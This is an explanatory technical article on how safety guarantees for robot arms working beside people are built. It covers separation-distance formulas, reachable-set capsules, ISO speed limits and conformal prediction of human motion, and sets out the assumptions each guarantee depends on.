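# Safety envelopes for robots near people: how bounded-deviation guarantees are established and what they assume

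## What a robot safety envelope is and what form its guarantee takes

A safety envelope is the set of robot states and commands allowed around people under a safety argument. Engineers usually write it as limits on where the robot may be, how fast it may move and how much energy it may carry into a contact. These limits normally rest on a bounded-deviation guarantee, which is a proof that the robot stays within a stated distance of its planned motion as long as disturbances (friction, an unexpected load, a late sensor reading) stay within a stated bound. The mathematics comes from control theory, and the practical need arose when industrial robots began working without fences around them.

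J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the first collaborative robots in 1996. These robots could share a workspace with people because they had no motive power and only steered while the worker pushed. Modern collaborative arms move under their own power, so they need another way to prevent harm.

The example from here on is one such arm, which stands at a workbench, picks parts out of a tray and passes them to a worker on the other side. The parts differ in weight, the worker reaches in whenever they choose, and a steel fixture on the bench could trap a hand.

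### Why checking the program is not enough

If an arm runs one fixed program, its path repeats on every cycle, so an engineer can work out where it is at each moment and measure the force at the few places where it might strike someone. This does not work for robots that learn, because their programs change. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes a company whose robots learn from the people beside them. A worker shows the robot a task, watches its attempt and corrects it on the spot, and each correction produces a different program. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes a research system in which AI coding agents experiment on a physical robot, write code, refine it from the results, deploy it and keep the useful pieces for later. The system reached an average success rate of 91.1% on eight real manipulation tasks, but this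 does not limit what the arm does in the other 8.9% of attempts, and the system may soon replace the code that was tested.

Freezing the program after training would help only partly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as still out of reach, and recommends enforcing a verified envelope while the system runs. Freezing also doesn't protect people during training, when, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, the robot's exploration can injure people nearby. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that a robot needs formal guarantees during learning as well as afterwards.

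Engineers can leave the controller uncertified and certify a smaller component between it and the motors. An early example is the Simplex architecture, which was first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them drives the system. For the arm at the bench, the untrusted controller is the one learned so far. The safe controller brakes the arm to a standstill, and the monitor checks in every cycle whether braking would still stop it in time. Only the monitor and the braking need a proof. Both are small, but the switching rule has to be designed for the particular machine.

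In principle, this separation does not reduce performance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that a perfect filter would override only those commands that take the robot directly out of the largest possible safe set, so the task controller could still find the best behaviour that safety allows. But nobody can compute that filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters are more cautious, which usually makes the robot slower or more hesitant.

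*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what must be true for the safety argument to still hold when the controller is changed, in the case of a gate that admits or rejects commands. Its no-bypass condition requires that every command reach the motors through the gate, and that the gate's decision not depend on information from the controller. An arm would break this condition if its gate relied on the learning software to report the weight of the part in the gripper.

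Retries are a less obvious problem. Suppose that the gate tests each proposed command and has a 5% chance of passing a bad one, and that at some moment every available command is bad. If the controller keeps proposing commands until one passes, and the tries are independent, the chance that a bad command gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, within ten tries and 92% within fifty. Ordinary planners retry all the time, so this can happen without malice. Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify a whole set of commands at once and bound the chance that the set contains any bad one. The bound then holds whichever command the controller picks from the set, even if someone replaces the controller mid-run. There is also a legal reason to keep learning out of the trusted part, since self-evolving safety components need third-party assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation, according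 to the European Parliament's summary.

### State, disturbance and the sets built from them

Hsu and colleagues describe a robot and its surroundings by a rule that gives the next state from the present one:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

The *state* x holds everything needed to predict what comes next. For the arm at the bench, this means its joint angles and speeds, the part in its gripper, and the position and speed of the worker's hands, arms and head. The *command* u is what the controller sets in each control cycle k, such as the motor torques. The *disturbance* d is everything else that changes the state, such as friction, motor wear, or a part heavier than the model assumes. Nobody knows d in advance, so the proof needs a set D that contains it, and the size of D is the disturbance bound. Hsu and colleagues also include sensor error in d. Near people, it helps to keep sensor error and the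 worker's own movement separate, because the evidence for them comes from different places. A motor can be tested on a rig, but finding out how fast workers reach requires studying people. The rule steps from one cycle to the next, so a careful proof also has to cover the time in between.

Designers then write down a *failure set* F of states that must never occur, for example any state in which the gripper strikes the worker's head at speed. Failure can already be unavoidable in a state outside F. If the arm is swinging at full speed and the worker's hand is five centimetres from its path, the arm has not yet hit the worker, but no command can prevent the blow. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can make a later failure unavoidable. A *safe set* therefore contains only states from which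 the robot can stay out of F for all future time.

Checking safety over all future time is difficult, so the usual method is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. To show that a set is invariant, one proves that from any state in the set, and for every disturbance in D, the controller has a command that keeps the next state in the set. Repeating this step covers all future time. An invariant set that contains no failure state is a safe set. An obvious safe set for the arm consists of all the positions in which it stands still and traps nobody. The arm can stay in this set forever by never moving, but such a robot is of little use, as Hsu and colleagues point out. A useful safe set also includes moving states from which the arm can brake to a standstill before it harms anyone. Large safe sets are much harder to find than small ones.

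Checking whether the arm can brake in time requires the *reachable set*, which is every state the system could be in at a given time under any allowed input and disturbance. The *reachable occupancy* is the corresponding region of space that a body could occupy. For the arm, this region is a *tube*, the planned motion widened on all sides by the largest possible tracking error. For the worker, it is a ball around each hand that grows over time. A hand that can move at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 16 centimetres of where it started after a tenth of a second. If the tube and the ball do not meet before the arm has stopped, the arm cannot hit that hand while moving, given the assumptions.

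*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system built on this test. Nobody can compute exact reachable sets in general, so SARA shield computes larger sets that contain them. As a result, the arm may brake unnecessarily, but the check does not miss a possible collision.

### The guarantee is a conditional

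With these sets in hand, the guarantee for the arm has the following form. If

- the initial state lies in a given safe set,
- the disturbance lies in D at every step,
- the worker's motion lies in a given set of possible motions, and
- the sensing error lies within a given bound,

then the state never enters F.

A safety guarantee only gives conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. Hsu and colleagues complain that critics instead read such guarantees as claims of "absolute safety" and then object that the standard is impossible. Brunke and colleagues likewise write that guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

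The guarantee for SARA shield depends on many assumptions. Thumm and colleagues assume that sensors locate the worker with bounded error and delay, that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, and that the arm follows its planned path with bounded error. They also assume that the system has a map of every fixed object against which the arm could trap someone, and that the worker does not actively push a hand into contact that would hurt. They take body sizes from the 95th percentile of a German standard, and expect somebody to inform the system when a particularly large person works next to the robot. Most of these assumptions are reasonable in a factory, but if any of them fails, the guarantee may no longer hold.

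Suppose the worker at the bench drops a part and snatches at it at 2.5 metres per second, which is above the speed limit assumed in the theorem. The theorem is still true, but it no longer covers this worker, so nobody has ruled out the arm hitting them.

The *then* part of the guarantee is also limited, because F contains only the harms that someone specified. The arm could drop a heavy part on the worker's foot without the state ever entering F. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" when a person runs into it. They hold that safety depends on the environment, the task and the person's actions as well as on the robot. SARA shield excludes that case by assumption, which is probably all a controller's proof can do.

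### Worst case, probability and the physical machine

The conditional above is a worst-case guarantee, which the literature also calls robust. It covers every sequence of disturbances in D, however unlucky. A probabilistic guarantee starts from a distribution over disturbances and allows a small probability of failure δ:

P(xₖ ∉ F for all k ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Hsu and colleagues point out that when δ is above zero, harm can occur even if every modelling assumption holds. Under a worst-case guarantee, harm means that an assumption was false or that the proof or software contained a mistake. This makes accidents easier to investigate, but the investigator may well find that the assumed bound was too optimistic.

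A guarantee with a small failure probability δ must also state the period δ covers, because some methods bound the chance of failure in each control cycle instead of over the whole run. If an arm runs 1,000 cycles a second and each cycle has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure within an hour is about 97%.

Brunke and colleagues add a weaker level, at which the designer encourages safety, for instance by penalising the learning algorithm whenever the arm comes too close to the worker. This may work well in practice, but it does not guarantee that any particular handover will be safe.

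Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where failures may be acceptable if they are rare enough. They worry more about self-driving cars, because a statistical assessment can miss rare, extreme events. The arm at the bench is arguably closer to the car, since it repeats the handover all day and one bad failure can break a hand. In practice, worst-case and probabilistic guarantees mix. SARA shield computes a worst-case bound on the arm's energy and compares it with a threshold below which injury to the relevant body part is unlikely, so its guarantee also depends on a statistical fact about human bodies.

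Both kinds of guarantee are proved for a model, defined by f and D, and not for the arm itself. Hsu and colleagues remark that some choice of f and D will always fit whatever a machine has done. They give a deliberately trivial example in which the next state equals the disturbance and the disturbance can be anything. That model is true of every robot, but nothing useful follows from it. A smaller D makes it possible to prove more, but the real arm may then do something that the model excludes.

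A guarantee about the machine therefore also depends on the empirical claim that the model allows for everything the arm does. A finite number of measurements can refute this claim but not prove it. In the SARA shield experiments, a standard feedback controller moves the arm. Thumm and colleagues assume a bound on its tracking error and cite earlier work that established such bounds for another controller by checking a model against measurements. Relying on earlier work in this way is reasonable in research, but anyone installing the arm at the bench would have to establish the bound for that arm.

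### Keeping away and touching gently

One way to protect the worker, called *speed and separation monitoring*, is to stop the arm before they can reach it. In its simplest form, a light curtain surrounds the arm, and the arm stops when anyone crosses it. Better versions track the person and allow for how quickly the arm can brake, so it can keep working with someone as close as about 0.2 metres, according to Thumm and colleagues, and can resume when the person steps back. The harm condition is no contact with a moving arm. This is inconvenient for handovers, because the arm must be at rest whenever the worker takes a part.

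*Power and force limiting* permits contact, but only at speeds and forces below the limits for pain or injury. Zanella and colleagues argue that safety cannot rely only on avoiding contact, because contact may be intentional, unavoidable or necessary for the task. The tolerable speed and force depend on the body part, the shape of what hits it and especially whether the person can move away. A hand caught between the gripper and the steel fixture (a *constrained contact*) is in much more danger than one that the arm knocks aside. SARA shield uses both approaches, letting the arm move fast while contact is impossible and slowing it when contact becomes possible.

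Filling in the conditional guarantee for the arm at the bench involves seven linked topics. The first is the *person*, specifically how far a hand can travel before the arm stops. *Contact* concerns how hard a touch that hand can take, and *deviation* is how far the arm may stray from its plan. *Enforcement* checks every command against these quantities, and *learning* can continue as long as the commands it produces go through that check. *Measurement* relates the model to the physical arm, and *deployment* puts the arm to work at other benches, beside people nobody has measured.

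## How far from a person a robot must be able to stop

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm at the bench must always be able to stop before the worker can touch it. The distance this requires depends on how fast both move, how long the arm needs to react and brake, and how accurately the sensors locate them. Engineers usually calculate it with a formula from *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization commonly called ISO/TS 15066.

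### The protective separation distance

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula, which adds up six distances:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

To see where the terms come from, suppose that a camera reports the position of the worker's hand, and that the hand then heads straight for the arm while the arm moves towards the hand. For a reaction time Tr the arm carries on as before, because the camera, the safety controller and the motor drives all need time to respond. The arm then brakes for a time Ts. The hand keeps coming throughout, so at a constant speed vh it covers

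Sh = vh × (Tr + Ts)

The arm keeps its speed vr during the reaction time. If it then decelerates at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half of vr, so

Sr = vr × Tr and Ss = vr × Ts / 2

The intrusion distance C is how far a body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor registers it. A light curtain with widely spaced beams lets a hand some way through, whereas C can be zero for a camera that tracks the hand all the time. Zd and Zr are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. (Zr depends partly on how well the arm follows its plan.)

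The table below gives the result for a worker approaching at 1.6 metres per second and an arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and can brake from 1 metre per second to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. With the same deceleration, the arm brakes from 0.5 metres per second in 0.15 seconds.

| Term | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sh, worker's travel | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Sr, arm's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
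| Ss, arm's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C, intrusion | 0 | 0 |
| Zd, uncertainty about the worker | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Zr, uncertainty about the arm | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| **Total** | **0.95 m** | **0.55 m** |

The worker's travel makes up about two thirds of the 0.95 metres. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it shortens the braking time, during which the worker keeps approaching. With these values, and the arm's speed v in metres per second, the formula becomes S = 0.22 + 0.58v + 0.15v². The required distance never falls below 0.22 metres, however slowly the arm moves, so the arm has to stand still when the worker is closer than that.

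The person's hand and the robot's arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second until braking begins, so another 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres and brings the total to 1.21 metres. An extra 0.1 seconds of braking time, perhaps because the gripper holds a heavy part, would add 0.21 metres. A perfectly accurate camera would save only 0.05 metres, so an engineer who can afford only one improvement should probably buy a faster sensor rather than a more accurate one.

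Some sensors detect people too late for this method. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention a capacitive skin on the robot's surface with a range of only two to five centimetres. In the example, a hand moves 16 centimetres before the arm starts to brake.

According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, ISO also allows engineers to use the current speeds of the arm and the worker in place of fixed worst-case values. Using the arm's current speed is reasonable because its controller sets that speed. Using the worker's is riskier. If the worker's hand is at rest, Sh drops to zero and the total to 0.31 metres, but the worker may start reaching a moment later. The worker's measured speed is therefore only useful together with a limit on how quickly it can change.

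### From a circle to capsules

A single distance applies equally in every direction around the worker, even when the arm is moving away. *SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues) presents an open-source tool that separately computes the space each body part could occupy. SARA shield uses this method for its predictions. SaRA's regions cover everything the worker could do within assumed limits, so they are larger than those from statistical predictions of what the worker will probably do.

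The tool starts from measured positions of the joints. The growing ball around each joint has, after a time t, the radius

r(t) = δ + vmax × t

where δ is the measurement error and vmax the joint's assumed top speed. To cover a forearm, SaRA takes the balls around the elbow and the wrist, fills in the space between them and adds the forearm's thickness. The result is a *capsule*, which consists of all points within a fixed distance of a line segment. The head, hands and feet get plain balls, and the whole body takes 14 shapes. The prediction runs for the system's delay plus the time the arm needs to brake, so a slower sensor or a faster arm makes every shape larger.

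Schepp and colleagues set vmax to 2.0 metres per second, the measurement error to 4 millimetres and the radius of a hand to 20.5 centimetres. The arm in the example needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so with these values the ball around each hand would grow to a radius of 1.01 metres.

Other capsules enclose the space each link of the arm sweeps through. Two capsules overlap exactly when the shortest distance between their centre lines is no greater than the sum of their radii, which a computer can check quickly. Until the arm has stopped, the check compares where the arm and the worker could be at the same moment, so the worker can safely reach into a space the arm has already left.

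SaRA also has a model that uses the joint's measured velocity. The ball then moves along at that velocity, and its radius grows as

r(t) = δ + δv × t + amax × t² / 2

where δv is the error in the velocity and amax is the highest acceleration allowed for that body part. A third, simpler model puts a ball around each shoulder that is large enough for a fully stretched arm. All three contain every position the worker can reach within the limits, so the motion is safe if any one of them stays clear of the arm.

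Measured velocities help a mobile robot among pedestrians far more than they help an arm next to someone's hands, because a walking body changes speed much more slowly than a hand. Schepp and colleagues allow a hand to accelerate at 50 metres per second squared. For a hand at rest, the acceleration model then gives a smaller ball than the speed model only for about the first 0.08 seconds, but the robot arm in their experiments needed 0.187 seconds on average to brake. Liu, Roehm and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, allow pedestrians only 0.6 metres per second squared. Over 1.6 seconds, that lets a pedestrian deviate by about 0.8 metres from a straight walk at constant speed, before sensor error, while a speed limit of 2.0 metres per second alone would allow 3.2 metres in any direction.

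The computation is fast enough for ordinary robot controllers, which run one cycle every 500 to 4,000 microseconds. In Schepp and colleagues' most demanding experiment, computing all three human models and testing them against the arm took 22.2 microseconds on average and 98 at most. An earlier system, described by Pereira and Althoff in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*, took between 373 and 530 milliseconds on average for steps that lasted 80 or 100 milliseconds. That system also had to predict the arm's own motion and check its motor torques, so the figures are not directly comparable.

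### Where 1.6 metres per second comes from

All of these calculations need a maximum speed for the worker. SARA shield uses 1.6 metres per second, for which Thumm and colleagues cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains and similar safeguards. That edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), describes its walking and arm speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps this wording, adds an annex explaining the formulae and values, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. Both editions exclude running, jumping and falling, and the 2024 edition notes that other kinds of approach can be faster.

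Practical experience can show that people rarely get hurt when safeguards are placed at these distances. A worst-case proof requires the stronger assumption that no hand ever moves faster than the limit, which is false and which ISO does not claim.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the standard's speeds as 2.0 metres per second for the upper limbs and 1.6 for walking. Engineers first calculate the distance with 2.0. If the result is above half a metre, they may recalculate with 1.6, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. This is presumably because a hand can lunge only about an arm's length before the body has to follow.

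Researchers have read the standard in different ways. Pereira and Althoff give the speeds the other way round, with 1.6 metres per second for the upper limbs and 2.0 for walking, while Schepp and colleagues use 2.0 for every body part. Althoff co-wrote both papers and the one on SARA shield, so these differences arose within a single research group.

When the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the choice between walking speed and upper-limb speed makes no difference under Pilz's rule, because both give a distance above half a metre. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second for a handover, the formula gives 0.37 metres with the walking speed and 0.44 metres with the upper-limb speed, and the rule requires the larger value. A flat limit of 1.6 metres per second therefore has the least support for close work with hands, where 2.0 would be the better choice.

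The 2024 edition also has a distance for machines that move, which according to Pilz includes the term

SM = v₀ × T − (d/2) × tm² + (a/2) × t²

Here v₀ is the machine's speed at the start, T the whole response time, d the deceleration, tm the braking time, a the acceleration that is still possible and t the response time of the safety controller. If a is zero, SM for the example arm is 0.25 metres, which equals Sr + Ss. The last term accounts for an arm that is still speeding up when the worker approaches, which the simple expression for Sr omits.

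### How fast people actually move

Liu and colleagues compared their pedestrian model with the recorded movements of 420 people on a street in Zurich. They made 20,084 test cases from the recordings and checked whether each person stayed inside the predicted region for 1.6 seconds. The person did so in 98.8% of cases. Of the 241 failures, 229 involved people moving faster than 2.0 metres per second and 12 involved people changing direction too quickly.

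The 20,084 test cases are not independent, because there were almost 50 per person. Liu and colleagues also chose the acceleration limit using the same video, so the small number of failures from turning is weaker evidence for the model. They conclude that the model fits people who only walk and do not turn abruptly, and that a production plant could enforce such behaviour. That may be realistic for walking, but a rule would not prevent people from stumbling.

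The evidence that hands stay below 2.0 metres per second is weaker. In the SaRA experiments, a person punched and headbutted towards the arm, and every tracked point stayed inside the predicted regions. This does not show that the punches stayed below that speed, because the ball around a hand starts with a radius of about 20 centimetres. Over the average prediction time of roughly 0.2 seconds, a tracked point that started at the ball's centre could average 3 metres per second and still be inside, although the fingertips might not be. SaRA's acceleration limit of 50 metres per second squared suggests that hands can go faster than 2.0 metres per second, since a hand accelerating at that rate from rest would reach 3.2 metres per second within 10 centimetres.

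Someone who trips beside the bench could easily move faster than the assumed limit of 1.6 metres per second. In a rough calculation that treats a person 1.7 metres tall as a stiff, uniform rod toppling over, the head passes that speed at a lean of about 18 degrees and reaches 3.8 metres per second at 45 degrees. Actual speeds will differ because people bend, step and grab at things as they fall.

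### When a person exceeds the limit

A worker who moves faster than the assumed speed limit is often in no danger. The system measures the worker's position again in every cycle, so if a hand moves too fast two metres away, the next prediction starts from a closer position. Exceeding the limit is dangerous when the robot arm is already moving as fast as its distance from the worker permits.

Suppose the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, exactly 0.95 metres from the worker's hand, when the worker snatches at a falling part at 2.5 metres per second. Even with accurate sensors, the hand meets the arm after about 0.29 seconds, while the arm is moving at about 0.37 metres per second. Recognising the snatch would not help, because the arm is already braking as hard as the calculation allows. The margin for sensor error gives a little protection, since with exact measurements the arm could stop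 before a hand moving at up to 1.75 metres per second reached it.

The separation calculation puts no limit on the force of such a collision, so a designer might assume from the start that people move faster. Allowing for the snatch requires a separation of 1.31 metres, and allowing for a fall at 3.8 metres per second requires 1.83 metres. At a bench where the worker stands within arm's reach, the robot would then hardly ever run at full speed. Liu and colleagues suggest switching to a more cautious model once the robot sees someone behaving unusually. This works for a person already running when the robot first sees them from far away, but it can't protect against a sudden movement at close range.

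### People the sensors do not see

Both the formula and the capsules start from a measured position. If the sensors miss a person, there is no capsule for that person, so the test finds no overlap and the arm continues at full speed. In the SaRA experiments, a motion capture system calculated joint positions from markers on the person's body, so it would not have detected a visitor without markers. Schepp and colleagues note that the method also works with depth cameras and light curtains, which need no markers. The guarantee still depends on the sensor detecting everyone.

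Misclassification can have a similar effect. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose shorter separation distances for objects, such as driverless carts, than for people, because hitting an object only costs money. They tell people and carts apart with thermal cameras, which detected a person up to four metres away. But clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal, and if the system mistakes a well-covered worker for a cart, it applies the shorter distance to the worker.

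Even a reliable sensor can have its view blocked. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe the monitoring as the task of external observer systems built into the workcell. At the bench, the steel fixture or the arm itself might hide a hand from a camera in such a system. Schepp and colleagues leave occlusion to future work but cite methods for mobile robots and road vehicles that assume every hidden area contains a person who could emerge at top speed.

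Pereira and Althoff do something similar with a light curtain. The curtain can't detect where along its length someone crosses, so they assume that a person could be anywhere behind it. After a time t, the person could be anywhere behind a flat boundary that has moved from the curtain towards the robot by vmax × (tr + t), where tr is the curtain's response time. The proof holds whether or not anyone is there, but it assumes that nobody is already inside the curtain. In its 2024 edition, ISO tells designers to consider the possibility that someone is already inside, along with undetected access to the danger zone.

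Assuming a person in every hidden area can slow the robot down a lot. If the fixture hides a space 0.3 metres from the arm's path, the values from the example limit the arm to 0.13 metres per second as it passes that space, or 0.06 metres per second if a hidden hand may move at 2.0 metres per second. Moving the fixture, or adding a second camera that sees behind it, would let the arm go faster whenever the space is empty.

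## Narrower predictions of human motion and the probability attached to them

The volume of the worst-case ball around a hand grows with the cube of time. At 2.0 metres per second, and leaving out measurement error, the ball has a volume of 0.03 cubic metres after a tenth of a second. By the time the arm at the bench has stopped, 0.4 seconds after the measurement, the ball is 1.6 metres across and has a volume of 2.1 cubic metres. A ball that size covers most of a workbench, so the arm would stop almost whenever the worker's hands were on the bench, even if the worker was only sorting screws.

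Hands move more predictably than a speed limit alone implies. A learned motion predictor uses the last second or two of movement to forecast where each joint will be next. If its forecasts are usually right to within 20 centimetres, the arm only has to avoid a ball of that radius around each forecast position, which is much smaller than the ball based on the speed limit. But a joint can be outside the smaller ball even if the worker keeps to the speed limit, so the designer has to know how often that happens. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing the radius so that such misses stay below a chosen rate. It works with any predictor and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

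### From recorded errors to a radius

Suppose that a predictor forecasts the position of the worker's right hand 0.4 seconds ahead. The engineer holds out some recorded reaches that played no part in training the predictor. For each of these calibration reaches, the engineer runs the predictor and measures the distance between the forecast and where the hand really went. This distance is the *score*. With n scores sorted from smallest to largest and an allowed miss rate ε, the engineer takes the score at position

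k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the radius of the ball around every later forecast.

Suppose 19 calibration reaches have errors of 2 to 17 centimetres in steps of one, and of 19, 22 and 31 centimetres. For a miss rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 22 centimetres. The arm then keeps out of a ball with a radius of 22 centimetres instead of 80.

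This works because, if the next reach and the 19 old ones all come from the same source in no particular order, the error on the next reach is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, from smallest to largest. It exceeds 22 centimetres only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20.

Lower miss rates require more calibration data. For a 5% miss rate, k is 19 and the radius is 31 centimetres. For 1%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the method returns an infinite radius. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration reaches.

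### What the probability refers to

The argument about ranks requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but successive frames of a video are not, because each depends on the one before. *CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating each whole movement as a single draw, so the joints and moments within it may depend on each other in any way.

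If the new reach is exchangeable with the calibration reaches, then

P(‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε

where ŷ is the forecast, y the hand's actual position and q the radius. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that this probability averages over the choice of calibration data as well as over the next reach. In practice, an engineer calibrates once and keeps the result, which may be unlucky. With 19 reaches and a 10% target, there is about an 8% chance that the radius covers fewer than 80% of future reaches. With 1,000 reaches, coverage stays above 87% in 99 calibrations out of 100.

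The guarantee also averages over people. If nine workers in ten stay inside the ball 99% of the time and the tenth only 9% of the time, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, even though it barely protects the tenth worker. Similarly, a predictor can be accurate while a worker sorts screws and still meet the overall average if most of its misses occur when the worker reaches towards the arm.

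### A vision system with a 99.99% target

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst-case human prediction in SARA shield with a conformal one. The system finds the person's joints in two camera images and triangulates their 3D positions. A neural network takes 50 such poses (two seconds at 25 frames per second) and forecasts 13 joints at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, with an uncertainty for each forecast.

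The score is the forecast error divided by this uncertainty, so the ball grows when a movement is hard to predict. Each of the 130 combinations of joint and forecast time has its own threshold. The errors are distances in real space. This matters because an earlier method calibrated its forecasts in a network's internal coordinates and, according to Thumm and colleagues, covered only 79.3% of actual poses when the target was 95%.

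The data are Human3.6M recordings of seven people doing everyday things such as eating, phoning and walking a dog. Thumm and colleagues trained the network on five people, calibrated it on half of the sixth person's recordings and tested it on the seventh person. The table compares their results for four models of the person. The radius is that of a ball with the median volume.

| Model of the person | Joint outside its ball | Median volume | Radius | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
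|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at 2.0 m/s | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 0.55 m | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 0.28 m | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one shared threshold | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 0.46 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 0.14 m | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The worst-case balls have 7.6 times the volume of the conformal ones and about twice the radius, so using the conformal balls lets the arm work about 27 centimetres closer. Joints left their conformal balls 1.6 times in 10,000, somewhat more often than the target of once in 10,000. Calibration was necessary, since the network's uncertainty estimates alone would have given 68 misses in 10,000. But Thumm and colleagues removed all test movements faster than 2.0 metres per second, so a snatch at 2.5 metres per second would not be included in any of the four models' miss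 rates.

A joint that leaves its predicted ball does no harm if the robot arm is elsewhere. To estimate how often a failed forecast leads to contact, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed forecasts 265 billion times at random positions around a simulated robot. In four replays, contact occurred even though the safety check had passed. Combining this result with the rate of failed forecasts gives at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999% confidence. That is just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, the reliability class that collaborative robots commonly need.

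In this simulation the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, but the worker at the bench shares the arm's space nearly all the time. If the risk grows in proportion to exposure, the risk for a full hour is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, well above the limit. Performance level d also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and the system has no redundant hardware. Processing takes a median of 66 milliseconds, with no proven upper limit.

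Thumm and colleagues also ran the system on a real Franka arm with a depth camera, and the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. They do not give the number of trials. The test shows that the parts work together, but it can't confirm a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

### People outside the calibration data

A new worker may be left-handed, in a hurry or wearing a bulky jacket, and so move differently from the people in the calibration data. Human3.6M contains no factory work. CHICO is a closer match, with recordings of 20 operators doing assembly tasks beside a robot, including 226 collisions. Wei and colleagues added conformal regions with a 90% target to a predictor and tested collision warnings on two of the operators. The share of collisions with a warning rose from 47% to 68%, but the share of warnings that were justified fell from 82% to 65%.

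One response is to detect unfamiliar people and movements. The vision system has a monitor that compares each image and movement with the training data. The monitor distinguished people from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but in the main experiment it removed only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts. The rest came from inputs that looked ordinary.

Monitoring also interrupts the robot. If the monitor rejects 5% of images at random, about 92% of the two-second windows contain at least one rejected image. Thumm and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with earlier forecasts. This reduces interruptions by 24%, but the system still had a valid motion forecast only 75% of the time. The calibration also does not cover forecasts built on other forecasts.

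Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, compute a warning signal inside the predictor from how unusual its internal features are. The 10% of forecasts with the strongest signal had 1.79 times the average error. The signal is useful for slowing the arm early, but they attach no formal guarantee to it.

Another approach is to enlarge the ball in advance. *Robust* conformal prediction stays valid as long as the new data differ from the calibration data by no more than a stated amount. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan a vehicle's path among other moving agents. One version allows every error to grow by up to a fixed distance and a share ρ of the movements to be completely different. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 calibration errors, wants a 10% miss rate and allows for 5 centimetres of extra error and a ρ of 5%. The radius is then the 95.2%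 quantile of the errors plus 5 centimetres, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 90.1% quantile.

This works much less well for rare failures, because ρ must be smaller than the miss rate. At the vision system's target miss rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 movements could be of a new kind, which nobody could guarantee for a newly hired worker.

The method also requires knowing the size of the shift. Rahaman and colleagues keep the shift small by measuring a feature of current conditions, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic calibration errors to match. They need real data from the same or similar conditions to estimate the remaining difference. They tested this in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten different shifts. With calibration data from one fixed setting and no replanning, the vehicle frequently violated its safety constraint. Both robust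 versions met the 90% target under all ten shifts. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when the forecasts missed their target, so poor coverage does not always make the vehicle unsafe.

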